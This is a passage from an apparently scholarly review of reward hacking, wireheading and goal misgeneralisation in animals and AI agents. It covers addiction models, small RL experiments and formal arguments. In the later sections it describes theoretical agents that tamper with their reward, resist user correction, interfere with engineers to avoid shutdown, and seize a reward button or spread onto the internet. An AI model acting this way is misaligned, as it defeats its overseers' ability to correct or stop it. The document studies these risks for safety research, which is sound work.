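*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* describes humanity as our only case of a process that created general intelligence. One failure in one attempt is weak evidence of how often such attempts fail. Even if only 5 per cent of them failed, the first would have a 5 per cent chance of failing, so by the usual statistical standard every failure rate from 5 to 100 per cent fits the evidence. Billions of people don't count as billions of cases, because they share nearly all their genes and much of their culture.

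Writers also picked humans as the example because humans behave unusually. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* points out that evolution also produced bacteria and trees, and that humans are a small part of life by most measures. This doesn't help much with AI, since a tree has no goals that could differ from fitness, but it does show that what evolution produced depends on which organisms one counts.

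One reason selection didn't prepare people for the pill is that it could only favour a desire for children over a desire for sex where the two led to different results, and for most of prehistory they seldom did. They sometimes did, since Cannell mentions that devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old, and the foragers Sotala describes had harsher methods. Developers, unlike selection, can place a system in situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes conflict, see which one it pursues, and train it again.

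The philosopher William MacAskill lists several such advantages. Developers can test a system in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to trick it. They can adjust its behaviour in fine detail, examine some of its internal workings, and train it away from a desire for power, which evolution often rewarded. For this reason, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considers animal breeding a better comparison. He thinks that if careful breeders had selected humans for friendliness and for accepting correction, people would probably have both traits, and that breeding would fail only at abilities far above those of present humans.

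*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* makes a related comparison. Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares respond to both comparisons by pointing to tests that nobody can run. A developer can't give a system a real opportunity to seize control of the world and then retrain it if it accepts. A fake opportunity may not convince a system clever enough to use a real one. Some goals might also appear only after a system has reflected on its values for a long time, or built successors. The defenders add that the book's argument was never meant to rest on evolution alone. It also needs the premises that developers will miss some unintended goals and will be unable to fix others, and contraception supports neither premise.

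Contraception does show that a long process of selection for one result can produce an intelligent being that understands the result and doesn't particularly want it. This one example is enough to show that training on an objective need not produce a desire for it. There are also examples in small AI systems. In the game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to run to the end, and ignored the coin when researchers moved it.

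A commenter on Cannell's essay separated this claim from others often attached to it. Nearly everyone agrees that a system trained on some objective may or may not end up wanting it. The dispute is over how likely such a system is to fail catastrophically when developers take no special precautions. The commenter would not estimate that probability without knowing the learning algorithm. For the kind of algorithm he expects developers to use, which he considers quite unlike evolution, he guessed 50 per cent.

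## Simulations: learners given a drug or a way to alter their reward

In a simulation, a researcher can write the learning rule, choose the reward and calculate which behaviour would have earned the most reward. Nobody can do that for a rat or a person. When a simulated learner behaves badly, the researcher can check whether its reward favoured the bad behaviour or whether it failed to learn a behaviour that would have earned more reward. Both problems happen, and they need different remedies.

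### A surge that learning can't cancel

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward stops teaching once the learner fully expects it. The neuroscientist David Redish proposed that some drugs never reach that point. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, assumes that dopamine carries the prediction error and that cocaine raises dopamine directly, whatever the animal expected. When his simulated learner takes the drug, its prediction error is

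δ = max{γ(R + V′) − V + D, D}

and it then corrects its old estimate:

V ← V + ηδ

As in the usual prediction error, V and V′ are the learner's old and new predictions, and R is the ordinary reward. D is the surge of dopamine from the drug, and η is the learning rate. The "max" picks the larger of the two quantities, so the error can't fall below D, however much reward the learner expects.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, nothing of value follows the reward, and there is no discounting. A natural reward of 1 produces an error of 1 on the first trial, which raises its value to 0.1. The next error is 0.9, which raises the value to 0.19, and each later increase is smaller. A drug with a surge of 1 and no ordinary reward produces an error of 1 on every trial, so its value rises by 0.1 each time without limit.

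| Trials | Value of natural reward | Value of drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 10.0 |

The result depends entirely on the lower limit on the error. If Redish had added D to the ordinary error without this limit, the learner would have raised its expectation, V, until it equalled R + D, and then stopped learning. The drug would then have behaved like a somewhat larger natural reward.

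In his own simulations, the drug had an ordinary reward of 1 and a surge of only 0.025, so at first it was about as attractive as any other reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, its value would take about 35 trials to reach 1 and another 400 to reach 2. This reproduces a slow change from casual to compulsive use, although neither the drug nor the learner's sensitivity to it changes. The learner also responds less to price than it does with natural rewards, because a fixed cost matters less as the drug's value grows. A large enough alternative reward can still draw the learner away from the drug, as payments for staying off cocaine do with some patients.

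When this learner takes the drug, the surge in its reward signal strengthens whatever led to the drug, so the learner returns to it, much as a rat returns to a lever. It does this without representing the reward signal or planning to trigger it. Pleasure plays no part in the process, and Redish considers the learned values closer to what Berridge calls wanting than to liking.

He thought it highly unlikely that value really grows without limit, because brains adapt to drugs. He also ran a version in which every dose made dopamine 1 per cent less effective. The learner behaved in much the same way, but all its values stayed finite. In the example above, the drug's value would level off near 10.

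If a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, it learns little about a light that is later presented with the tone before the food. This effect, called blocking, occurs because the tone already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from. Redish's model predicts that blocking should not occur with cocaine. The error never disappears, so the light should gain value too.

Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested this with rats and found that blocking did occur. Once the rats expected cocaine, they evidently stopped learning about new signals for it, which the floor in the equation rules out. However, in 2014 Adi Jaffe and colleagues reported that blocking was absent in rats that responded strongly to nicotine, which would fit the pattern in which a minority of animals behave as the hijack account predicts.

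Redish's model did better on another prediction, that trained rats would show two bursts of dopamine, one at the cue and one at the drug itself. He cites an experiment by Paul Phillips and colleagues that found both. This result supports the model less strongly than the blocking result counts against it, because cocaine raises dopamine whether or not rats keep learning from the rise, which is the point in question.

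The model also implies that alternatives should compete less well with the drug as use continues. But in Heyman's surveys, the yearly chance of recovering from cocaine dependence stayed roughly constant. Lenoir's rats still preferred saccharin after weeks of heavy cocaine use, although a defender of the model could say the drug's value needed longer to grow. The version with a ceiling fits these results better, but it is a weaker claim about what drugs do.

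Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, treats hijacked learning as one of several ways decision-making can fail. In some other models, a rat keeps its cocaine level near a set point by pressing the lever whenever the level drops. These models explain why the rate of pressing changes with dose size, which the original equation doesn't address.

### A snake with a drug

*Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018) was an early attempt to apply Redish's idea to AI. It uses the video game Snake, in which a snake moves around a grid and grows longer as it eats seeds. The game ends when the snake runs into a wall or itself, so a long snake is harder to steer.

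They added a "drug" fruit to an eight-by-eight grid. A seed was worth 20 points and lengthened the snake by one square. In the strongest condition, a drug was worth 120 points but lengthened the snake by eight squares. The snake started four squares long, which left 60 squares to fill. Filling them with seeds would earn 60 × 20 = 1,200 points, while filling them with drugs would earn about 900. A learner that always took the drug would therefore gain points faster at first but earn fewer in the long run.

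Behzadan and colleagues trained learners 20 times in each of three conditions. Learners scored best when the drug did nothing. When the drug gave reward, they scored lower and ate slightly more drugs than seeds, though not significantly more. The researchers suggest that these learners had settled on a mediocre strategy, and that more exploration during training might have fixed this.

This is thin evidence of addiction. Each drug also made the game harder by lengthening the snake, which could lower the scores of a learner with no special attraction to drugs. Nor did the experiment reach the conditions under which the theory predicted addiction. Behzadan and colleagues derived a formula for how large the drug's reward must be to guarantee it:

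(k − 1)/γ > n² − L

Here k is the drug's reward as a multiple of the seed's, n is the width of the grid and L is the snake's starting length. With k = 6 and γ = 0.9, the left side is 5.6 and the right side is 60. They describe this condition as satisfied, but the left side is too small by a factor of more than ten.

The drug fruit also lacks the defining feature of Redish's drug, because its reward, though large, is an ordinary one that the learner can come to expect like any other. Eating the fruit doesn't tamper with the learner's reward signal, so it isn't wireheading. At most it is reward hacking, and if the fruit offers the higher discounted return, eating it is the optimal behavior under the learner's reward function.

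### A reward for relieving needs

A natural way to prevent runaway reward-seeking is to limit how much reward a learner can get. Hunger works roughly like this, because food stops being attractive to an animal that has eaten enough. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether such a limit protects a learner that can alter its own needs.

The learner moves around a small simulated building. In the main task, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal pays up to 1 point, and slightly less the longer it takes. The learner also has three needs: to see something new, to pick something up and to open something. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. The learner's total need N is the sum of their squares, so it starts at

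N₀ = 3 × 0.5² = 0.75

At every step the learner receives the amount by which N has fallen, or loses the amount by which it has risen. Over an episode of T steps, these rewards add up to

(N₀ − N₁) + (N₁ − N₂) + … + (N₍T−1₎ − N_T) = N₀ − N_T

All the intermediate terms cancel. Since N can't be negative, no episode can earn more than 0.75 from relieving needs. If the learner satisfies a need, lets the need grow back and satisfies it again, it loses as much during the growth as it gains from the second relief. Metoyer proves that the same cap holds when later rewards count for less.

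In half the runs, Metoyer then gave the learner a way to tamper. One of its seven actions, which did nothing in the other runs, set all three needs to zero. Using this reset at the start of an episode gives an immediate reward of 0.75, and later uses give reward only for removing whatever need has grown back. The reset changes one of the reward function's inputs, not the function itself.

Learners solved the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it. In another task, which involved finding a key and fetching a ball from behind a locked door, they succeeded in 20 out of 20 runs without the reset and in none with it.

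The failed learners would have earned more by solving the task. An episode without success earns nothing from the task, so its total can't exceed 0.75. A learner that pressed the reset once and then followed a typical shortest solution of 17 steps would collect about 0.97 for the task plus almost all of the 0.75, or roughly 1.7. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task. At the settings where learners had the reset, the best solution always earned at least 1.46, even with later rewards discounted. The failed learners in the main task averaged about 0.7.

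An ideal reward maximiser would therefore press the reset once or twice and then go to the goal. This differs from *AIXIjs*, where tampering gives a reward so large that nothing else is worth doing. Here the reward function favours the intended behaviour, but the learning algorithm fails to find it.

"Wireheading" slightly overstates what the learners did, because their choices were close to random by the end of training. In the main task they usually picked up the key, but they opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent of episodes. A learner choosing at random would press the reset on 14 per cent of steps. These learners pressed it on 6 to 10 per cent of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19 to 27 per cent when needs grew faster. Metoyer accepts that it is safer to say the algorithm failed to learn the task than that it learned to tamper.

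The proposed explanation is that random behaviour is already rewarding enough. A random learner would press the reset about 91 times in a full episode, so its needs would stay low and it would collect most of the 0.75 without learning anything. The frequent small rewards from pressing might also obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer didn't test this. In the records, nearly all the learners in the main task reached the goal at least once by chance, half of them within about the first 27,000 of 2 million steps. But of the 77 runs that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task before getting worse.

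Most of these learners differ from people with addictions in an important way. The woman with the thalamic electrode gave up a life she already knew how to lead, but most of the learners never developed a competent routine in the first place, because an easy reward was always available.

Metoyer also charged the learner for every press, in the main task with slow-growing needs:

| Price per press | Runs solved, out of 20 | Presses per 100 steps |
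|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0 |
| No reset available | 20 | – |

A penalty of 0.1 is small compared with the reward for the task, and it restored success in every run, although the learners took longer to succeed. In a simplified version of the building, an ideal learner would stop pressing at a penalty of about 0.011, which is between the penalty that failed and the one that worked. This remedy works only if the designer knows that the reset exists and can penalize its use.

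At the same setting, learners with no reward for needs solved the task in 11 of 20 runs. Learners with that reward solved it in all 20 runs without the reset, but in only 1 of 20 with a free reset. The reward greatly helped learning unless learners could satisfy their needs directly, in which case they did worse than learners without it.

Some learners without the reset failed in another way. When needs grew quickly, they picked up the key and dropped it over and over, because each pick-up relieved one need. This is reward hacking, but it left the learners worse off than when they started, because the other two needs rose to near their maximum. At one fast rate of growth, 18 of 20 runs ended this way, but none did in the other task.

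Metoyer is the only author of this preprint, which tests one learning algorithm in two small environments. Metoyer never varied the algorithm's setting that encourages random behaviour, although near-random behaviour is what needs explaining. The calculation that solving earns more reward came after the experiments. Metoyer wrote down predictions before most of the training, but only private records show when. Nine of the 23 hypotheses failed, including the predictions that a penalty of 0.1 would leave most runs unsolved and that the key-dropping would spread to the other task.

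These failures make the report more credible, but they weaken its theory, because someone who understood why the learners failed should have predicted the effect of the price. The study is still a clear counterexample to the idea that a capped reward is safe. A cap can remove the incentive to neglect a task for a learner that has found the best behaviour, but a learner that hasn't found it doesn't respond to the same incentives and may still neglect the task. Metoyer uses biological drives only to motivate the study and makes no claim about how evolved rewards behave.

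### Rewarding the means

Even a perfect learner will go wrong if the reward function favours the wrong thing. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study one way this can happen. People value some things for their own sake and others because of what they lead to. If someone chooses vegetables over ice cream, an AI assistant may conclude that the person enjoys vegetables, when in fact the person dislikes them and wants to be healthy.

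Their example has three states. The learner spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. From there it can occasionally enter a middle state, where the reward is -1 per step. It can then stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M. After the goal, it returns to the common state and has to wait for another chance to enter the middle state.

Suppose M is 20 and the wait averages 100 steps. A full round then takes 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose also that the designer's reward function mistakenly gives 1 for the middle state, because people are pleased to see the learner get there. A full round then earns 21, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the middle state earns 1 per step. A learner that maximises the mistaken reward will therefore stay there forever, which is the worst possible result by the designer's real standard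 because it loses 1 at every step.

Marklund and colleagues describe such errors with a formula. Write r for the true reward of a state and V for its value, which includes the rewards it leads to. A mistaken reward function r̂ conflates the two if, apart from a change of scale or starting point, it equals

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

where β lies between 0 and 1 and measures the degree of confusion. They prove that in this example any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, leads to the worst result if the goal pays enough and the wait is long enough.

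Such confusion can easily arise in training. In a common method, people choose the better of two short clips of a system's behaviour, and developers fit a reward function to their choices. The method assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip. If they also consider what the clip is likely to lead to, the fitted function will reward promising situations. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and suitable two-step clips, it rewards only value, so β is 1. Real data would be messier, and they concede that their exact definition probably won't hold outside simple examples.

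A real case with the same structure comes from earlier research on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A learner trained on human judgements had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The fitted reward function gave reward for being high on the ladder, and the learner stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Getting the key would have led to the end of the level, after which the learner could get no more reward.

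An environment is vulnerable when the goal is hard to reach repeatedly and some step towards it is easy to repeat but worth little in itself. The boat that circled for items in CoastRunners fits this description. Sex with contraception fits more loosely, if the standard is fitness, because people can repeat sex at will, while children come rarely and take years to raise. But people who use contraception often have children as well, so they are more like a learner that lingers in the middle state than one that never leaves it.

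Rewarding a means to a goal can help, as when a taste for novelty led the simulated birds to find worms. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to do this without leading the learner to pursue the means instead of the goal. The designer rewards progress and subtracts the same amount when progress is lost. In the three-state example, the learner would get a bonus for entering the middle state and lose it on leaving. Staying would earn no further bonus, so the learner would have no reason to wait there.

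Metoyer's reward for relieving needs has nearly the same form, since it adds reward when need falls and subtracts it when need rises, so the intermediate terms cancel. This form corrects which behavior earns the most reward, but it doesn't guarantee that a learner will discover that behavior, since Metoyer's learners failed even with it.

### Optimising part of what matters

Many proxies entirely omit some of what matters. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth examines and revises a model of this that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed in 2020. Neth describes the world by a list of features, such as how much happiness and beauty it contains. True utility, a measure of how good things are overall, depends on all of these features, but the proxy depends on only some. Each feature has a lowest possible level, and because resources are limited, beyond some point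 more of one feature means less of another.

If the proxy always rises when any feature it counts rises, then maximising it pushes every feature it leaves out to its lowest level. Suppose the proxy counts only happiness. As long as some beauty remains, giving up a little of it would free resources for more happiness and raise the proxy further. The proxy therefore reaches its maximum only when beauty is at its lowest level.

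Neth gives a numerical example. True utility is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best outcome is about 3.32 each of x and y, for a total true utility of 6.64. A process that maximises x alone ends with x at 4.25 and y at zero. This lowers true utility from 6 to 4.25 if the process starts with 3 of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if it starts with 2 of each, so in the second case fully maximising the proxy is better than doing nothing.

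Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argued that under a mathematical condition, true utility must eventually fall without limit. Neth objects that this follows only if the neglected features can fall far enough. In the example, these features stop at zero, which limits the damage. The condition also excludes every case where things can get only so bad, although a proxy can clearly do harm in those cases too.

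Neth suggests a different condition under which maximising a proxy has to end badly. The proxy leaves out some feature that is above its minimum today, and every possible world with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today's. A university department that maximises its number of publications could meet this condition if no quantity of papers would make up for their being completely trivial.

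This argument is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the condition. The theorem shows that the neglected features end up at their lowest level, and the condition is that this outcome is worse than the present. Anyone who doubts that a particular proxy will do harm can doubt the condition for that proxy. The argument is useful because it clarifies what a critic of a proxy needs to show, namely that something the proxy ignores is both valuable and at risk of being traded away.

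The model also doesn't predict how quickly true utility falls. Neth considers it a plausible remedy to use a proxy while it helps and stop when true utility begins to fall. But this requires knowing when that happens, and people often use a proxy because they can't measure true utility. Switching to a new proxy whenever the old one fails has the same problem.

For brains, the most doubtful assumption is that more of a rewarded thing always raises the proxy. The proof relies on this assumption because moving resources away from a neglected feature must increase the proxy. The assumption fails for appetites that can be satisfied. Once an animal has eaten enough, more food brings no more reward, so the animal has no reason to sacrifice sleep or safety for another meal. Rossi's mice kept pressing to have light shone on their dopamine neurons, without the decline in interest that food produces.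 The theorem therefore fits animals whose brains are stimulated directly, by electrode or optic fibre, better than animals that have eaten enough.

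## Formal arguments about artificial agents and their reward

A designer can define an artificial agent that, unlike a well-fed animal, always prefers more reward to less. Theorists have concluded that such an agent, if it could plan ahead and reach its own reward signal, would take control of the signal and then defend that control. This follows from the definition, so most of the disagreement is about whether the systems people train will fit it.

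### Agents that maximise reward

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagine a delusion box, a device that sits between an agent and everything it observes. At each step, the agent acts on the world and writes a short program for the box. The program can change any observation, including the reward, before it reaches the agent.

The agent picks the plan with the highest expected sum of future rewards, each of which lies between 0 and 1. With the box, it can get 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects from honest work if the box exists. Trying to use the box is worth at least P per step, even if the agent gets nothing when there is no box. Honest work is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes perfect rewards when there is no box. The agent will therefore use the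 box once

P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that earns 0.5 per step honestly will switch by the time it is 67 per cent sure of the box, and one that earns 0.9 will switch by the time it is 91 per cent sure. Agents that do better at the task switch later, but only an agent that already earns the maximum has no reason to switch.

Agents with some other aims would use the box too. An agent whose goal is to observe a certain result can program the box to show it, and one that wants to predict its observations can make them trivially predictable. The one exception Ring and Orseau found, an agent that wants to learn about the world, would not use the box because it can show only what the agent has put there. They suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for general AI. It would avoid deceiving itself, but if it cares only about knowledge, it has no particular reason to do what people want.

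Hibbard calls the delusion box a precise analogy to the rat with the electrode, though only for agents that learn from reward. Ring and Orseau compare it to human drug use, with the difference that their reward maximiser has to falsify only the reward, so it still perceives the world accurately and reasons as well as before.

### Why it would guard the signal

The simulated agent in *AIXIjs* plans six steps ahead. When the tile that lets it modify its sensors comes within that range, it stops searching for ordinary rewards and goes straight to the tile. Afterwards it does nothing useful but is harmless, as one might expect of such an agent. However, nothing in the grid can repair the sensors or switch the agent off, so it has no threats to defend against.

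Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can rewrite the agent's code. In their simplest case, it can only replace the agent with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets its own reward to 0. The original agent can give itself a reward of 1 at every step for as long as its code survives. The best behaviour for a reward maximiser is therefore the same as for an agent whose only goal is to survive.

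Suppose an agent has rigged its sensor to report a reward of 1 at every step and can run for 1,000 more steps, but expects a 1 per cent chance at each step that engineers will shut it down. Its expected total reward is about 99. Reducing the chance of shutdown to 0.1 per cent would raise the total to about 632. The agent therefore has a strong reason to interfere with the engineers, even though it already receives the largest possible reward at every step. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways an agent might make itself safe before it starts to delude itself.

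This depends on the agent caring about the distant future. An agent that counts only the next few rewards would gain little by defending itself. The rats in Routtenberg and Lindy's experiment behaved like short-sighted agents, since they chose stimulation over their only daily chance to eat. Starvation would have ended the stimulation too, so a far-sighted reward maximiser would have eaten first. The experiment shows that a reward signal can take over behaviour, but it is poor evidence that an agent would plan to protect its reward signal.

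### Designs that remove the incentive

An agent can choose between plans by imagining the future each would lead to and scoring that future with its current reward function, instead of comparing the rewards it would receive. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes this approach and traces it to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber.

Suppose a delivery robot's reward function gives one point per parcel. The robot can deliver ten parcels, or it can rewrite the function to give a million points for doing nothing. If it chooses the action with the highest predicted future reward, it will rewrite the function, because 1,000,000 is more than 10. If it instead scores both outcomes with its present function, it will deliver the parcels, because doing nothing scores 0.

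The same rule can make an agent resist correction. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent passes a certain square, a user corrects the mistake. On other squares, the agent can change the rewards for rocks and diamonds itself.

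- An ordinary reward maximiser makes rocks and diamonds both valuable and collects everything.
- An agent that judges plans by its current function, and foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that judges plans by its current function, and plans as if that function would guide all its later actions, has no reason to avoid the user. Once corrected, it collects diamonds.

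The third agent does what the designer wants because it ignores a fact about its own future. For the same reason, it won't protect its reward function from accidents, so a designer has to decide which risk is worse. The result also assumes that the reward function affects nothing except the agent's choices. If other agents could read the reward function, for example, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate.

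Judging plans by the current reward function doesn't help if the agent falsifies its inputs. In another of their examples, a self-driving car discovers a fault in its satellite receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. The reward function still gives points for arriving, but the location data it receives is false.

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Hibbard proposed a remedy based on how he thinks about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but believes they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs as his mental model represents them, not about having pleasant observations of dogs. A film about happy dogs wouldn't satisfy him, because he would know it was only a film.

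His agent uses its history of actions and observations to infer the most probable model of the world, including things it can't observe directly. It then calculates how good the situation is from the state of that model. If it considers taping a picture of a diamond over its camera, its model will contain the picture but no additional diamond, so the agent has no reason to do it.

The designer has to specify what the agent should value before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests using descriptions, images or recordings that the agent can later match to parts of the model. If nothing matches, or the wrong thing does, the agent fails. He demonstrates the design with two examples but doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents. The model also has to be accurate. In a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he points out that an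 inaccurate model can be a more urgent problem than wireheading, for example when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

### Learning what the reward stands for

A designer who can't specify the goal in advance might want the agent to learn it from rewards. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter treat each reward as evidence about an unknown utility function that the agent should maximise. They show that treating reward as evidence, as de Font-Reaulx thinks the human mind does, isn't enough to prevent wireheading.

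Consider a chess program that can either reach a neutral position or lose. It thinks there is a 2/3 chance that its designers consider losing bad (−1) and a 1/3 chance that they consider it good (+1). Both theories give the neutral position 0. On these beliefs, losing is worth

(2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3

so the program should avoid it. But suppose it can lose deliberately and also rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. If it takes that report at face value, it will become certain that losing is good, because only that theory predicts a reward of 1 after a loss. A program that judges the plan by the beliefs it will have afterwards gives it a value of 1, and chooses to lose.

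The program still pursues its goal, but it has rigged its evidence so that it will believe the goal is easy. De Font-Reaulx's agent avoids this because it discounts a signal that it knows someone has manufactured. Everitt and Hutter prevent it with a rule that allows an action only if, in every situation the action might lead to, the agent expects each reward with the probability that its beliefs about the goal imply. Before rigging the sensor, the chess program thinks a loss has only a 1/3 chance of deserving a reward of 1. Afterward it would be certain to see a 1, so the rule forbids rigging the sensor.

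The agent can still learn under this rule. Everitt and Hutter use the analogy of looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change how likely you think it is that the fridge has milk, but seeing milk should. Taping a picture of milk in front of your eyes before you look would break the rule.

They also tested the design in a small program with 20 possible states, some of which distorted the reward. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state where distortion raised the observed reward to the maximum, while their agent chose among the actions the rule allowed, which were usually free of distortion. The test mainly confirms that the mathematics works as intended. Their proof covers an agent that acts once and receives one reward. It also requires the agent's beliefs about goals and about rewards to agree whenever the sensor is working. The design does not prevent someone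 else from tampering with the sensor.

Everitt and Hutter relate their agents to Nozick's experience machine thought experiment. A reward maximiser would enter the machine, while an agent that cares about the state of the world would refuse. These designs show that an agent need not wirehead, however intelligent it is. But they assume that a designer decides how the agent compares its plans. In most current systems, developers choose the training method and the rewards, and the resulting network may compare plans in a way the developers did not choose, or not compare plans at all.

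### Reward as a cause of learning

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training usually won't produce a reward optimiser. He defines this as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

If a person rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens the computations that led the robot to recognise the rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. The reward can't strengthen thoughts about reward unless the robot was already choosing actions because of the reward. Turner points out that a blue wall might also have been present every time, and nobody assumes the robot will therefore seek out blue walls.

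Later the robot may discover that it could press the reward button itself. Turner asks why it would. If it cares about putting rubbish in bins, it can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press the button again, and that less rubbish would end up in bins. He thinks this is also why most people don't wirehead. They have come to care about things like their dogs, and they don't want to stop caring about them.

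Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward. If there were an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the planet, an algorithm that repeatedly updated the value of every situation would pass the drug's high value back, one step at a time, until a person who learned this way set off to find the drug without ever having tried it. Turner replies that the conditions for these proofs can't hold in the real world. Real learners haven't explored everything, and a robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

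A small example shows how much exploration matters. In each episode, an agent can do a task that pays 1 or pull a lever that sets off its reward signal and pays 10. A planner that maximises reward and has a correct model of the lever compares 10 with 1 and pulls it in the first episode. Another learner has no such model and only becomes more likely to repeat what has paid well. It tries the lever with probability 0.001 per episode. If that probability stays fixed, the chance that it never pulls the lever in 500 episodes is

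0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

With 5,000 episodes, the chance of never pulling the lever falls to less than 1 per cent. But if each success at the task makes the learner 1 per cent less likely to pull the lever than before, that chance stays at about 90 per cent, however long training lasts. Some algorithms strengthen an action only when its reward is higher than the learner's average. With such an algorithm, a learner that always receives a reward of 1 would keep its small chance of trying the lever, and would probably pull it in a long training run.

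Once this learner pulls the lever, the large reward makes another pull more likely, as happened with Olds's rats. The theory therefore doesn't rule out wireheading by accident. Turner advises keeping the button away from an AI system until it can understand what pressing it would do, as parents keep cocaine away from a baby.

His argument does not rule out other dangers. In a footnote, he cites Pope's remark that an AI system might seize the button to stop people from changing its values. The system would then be seeking power without seeking reward, but people would still have lost control of the button.

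### Learners that come to plan

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without learning to predict what each action will lead to. Critics answer that his argument doesn't hold even for these algorithms, because a simple training method can produce a policy that plans.

Suppose researchers train a simple network with no memory to choose between two levers, where the left gives a reward of 1 and the right gives nothing. It learns to pull the left lever. If they then stop the training and swap the levers, it keeps pulling the left one and gets nothing. Next they train a network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, and they swap the levers often during training. When they stop the training and swap the levers again, this network tries the old lever a few times, gets nothing, and switches to the other. Its internal settings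 haven't changed, so it must have learned a procedure for finding the reward. In 2016 Jane Wang and colleagues demonstrated this kind of learning in several tasks, including one designed to detect planning.

The second network follows reward in a way the first does not, so one can't infer what a trained system pursues from the simplicity of its training method. But following reward in this way is weaker than desiring it. The network has learned to use reward as a clue to which lever is good, and it might not act on a chance to alter the reward channel, because nothing in its training resembled one.

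AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, pursues predicted reward in a fairly literal sense. It looks ahead and favours moves that it predicts will lead to a win, which is what its reward measures. However, its model of the future contains only board positions, so it can't consider a plan to change how wins are counted. To behave like the theorists' agent, a system needs a model that includes its own reward signal as something it can affect. Systems that learn about computers and their own training are more likely to have such a model than systems that play Go.

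*Reward is not the optimization target* acknowledges some of this. Turner hadn't analysed what happens when developers train a language model on human writing and then use reinforcement learning, which is now common. He also accepts that training on many different tasks could favour thoughts about reward, because trying to get a high score helps with solving mazes and writing sonnets as well as with putting rubbish in bins.

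### A reward button on the wall

In *Reward button alignment*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn like a brain, examines a deliberately bad plan. Programmers connect the reward function of a very capable system to a button on a wall. The system sees someone press the button a few times, and each press delivers a large reward. Byrnes expects the system to want more presses, much as an animal wants a drug after a few doses. The programmers can then offer to press the button in exchange for work.

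The system would have to experience the button's reward, just as people become addicted to drugs by taking them rather than by hearing about them. It could then plan to get the reward again without thousands of repetitions, as someone who has enjoyed one meal at a restaurant can book another table and work out which bus to take during roadworks. Such a system would resemble Turner's learner in the lever example until it had pulled the lever a few times, and would then behave like the planner.

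Byrnes adds three conditions. The system should already understand the world well enough to recognise what happens when someone presses the button. The press has to be visible and come just before the reward, so that the brain-like learning he has in mind would attach value to it. Programmers should remove competing drives, such as curiosity, or make them much weaker than the button's reward.

The plan works only until the system can manipulate the programmers or take the button. The system might then force people to press the button, or build a robot to press it, and would have an incentive to remove anyone who could interfere. Byrnes discusses an earlier proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to pay an AI system with secret codes that its operators could destroy if it attacked. Byrnes considers this only slightly better than a button.

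In Byrnes's other case, the system sees no button. It writes an email, and the programmers pause it while they read and score the message. They then restart it and deliver the reward at once, so from the system's point of view the reward comes directly after sending the email. Byrnes expects it to find sending a good email satisfying in itself, as a hungry person finds swallowing food satisfying. The system would come to want different things in the two cases, even if the reward function and the people using it were the same, because it saw different events just before the reward.

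This supports Turner's view that a system learns to value whatever its learning process connects with reward, and shows that this can include a button. Byrnes doesn't think hiding the button would make the system safe, because he expects the system to copy itself onto the internet and seek power there.

He is also unsure how a desire for the button would develop. A person may avoid a drug because they expect to become addicted, and a system might avoid the button for a similar reason. One reader objected that people with addictions often want to stop wanting the drug, so a more intelligent system might remove its own desire for the button. Byrnes replied that people have many competing drives, and that his plan removes them.

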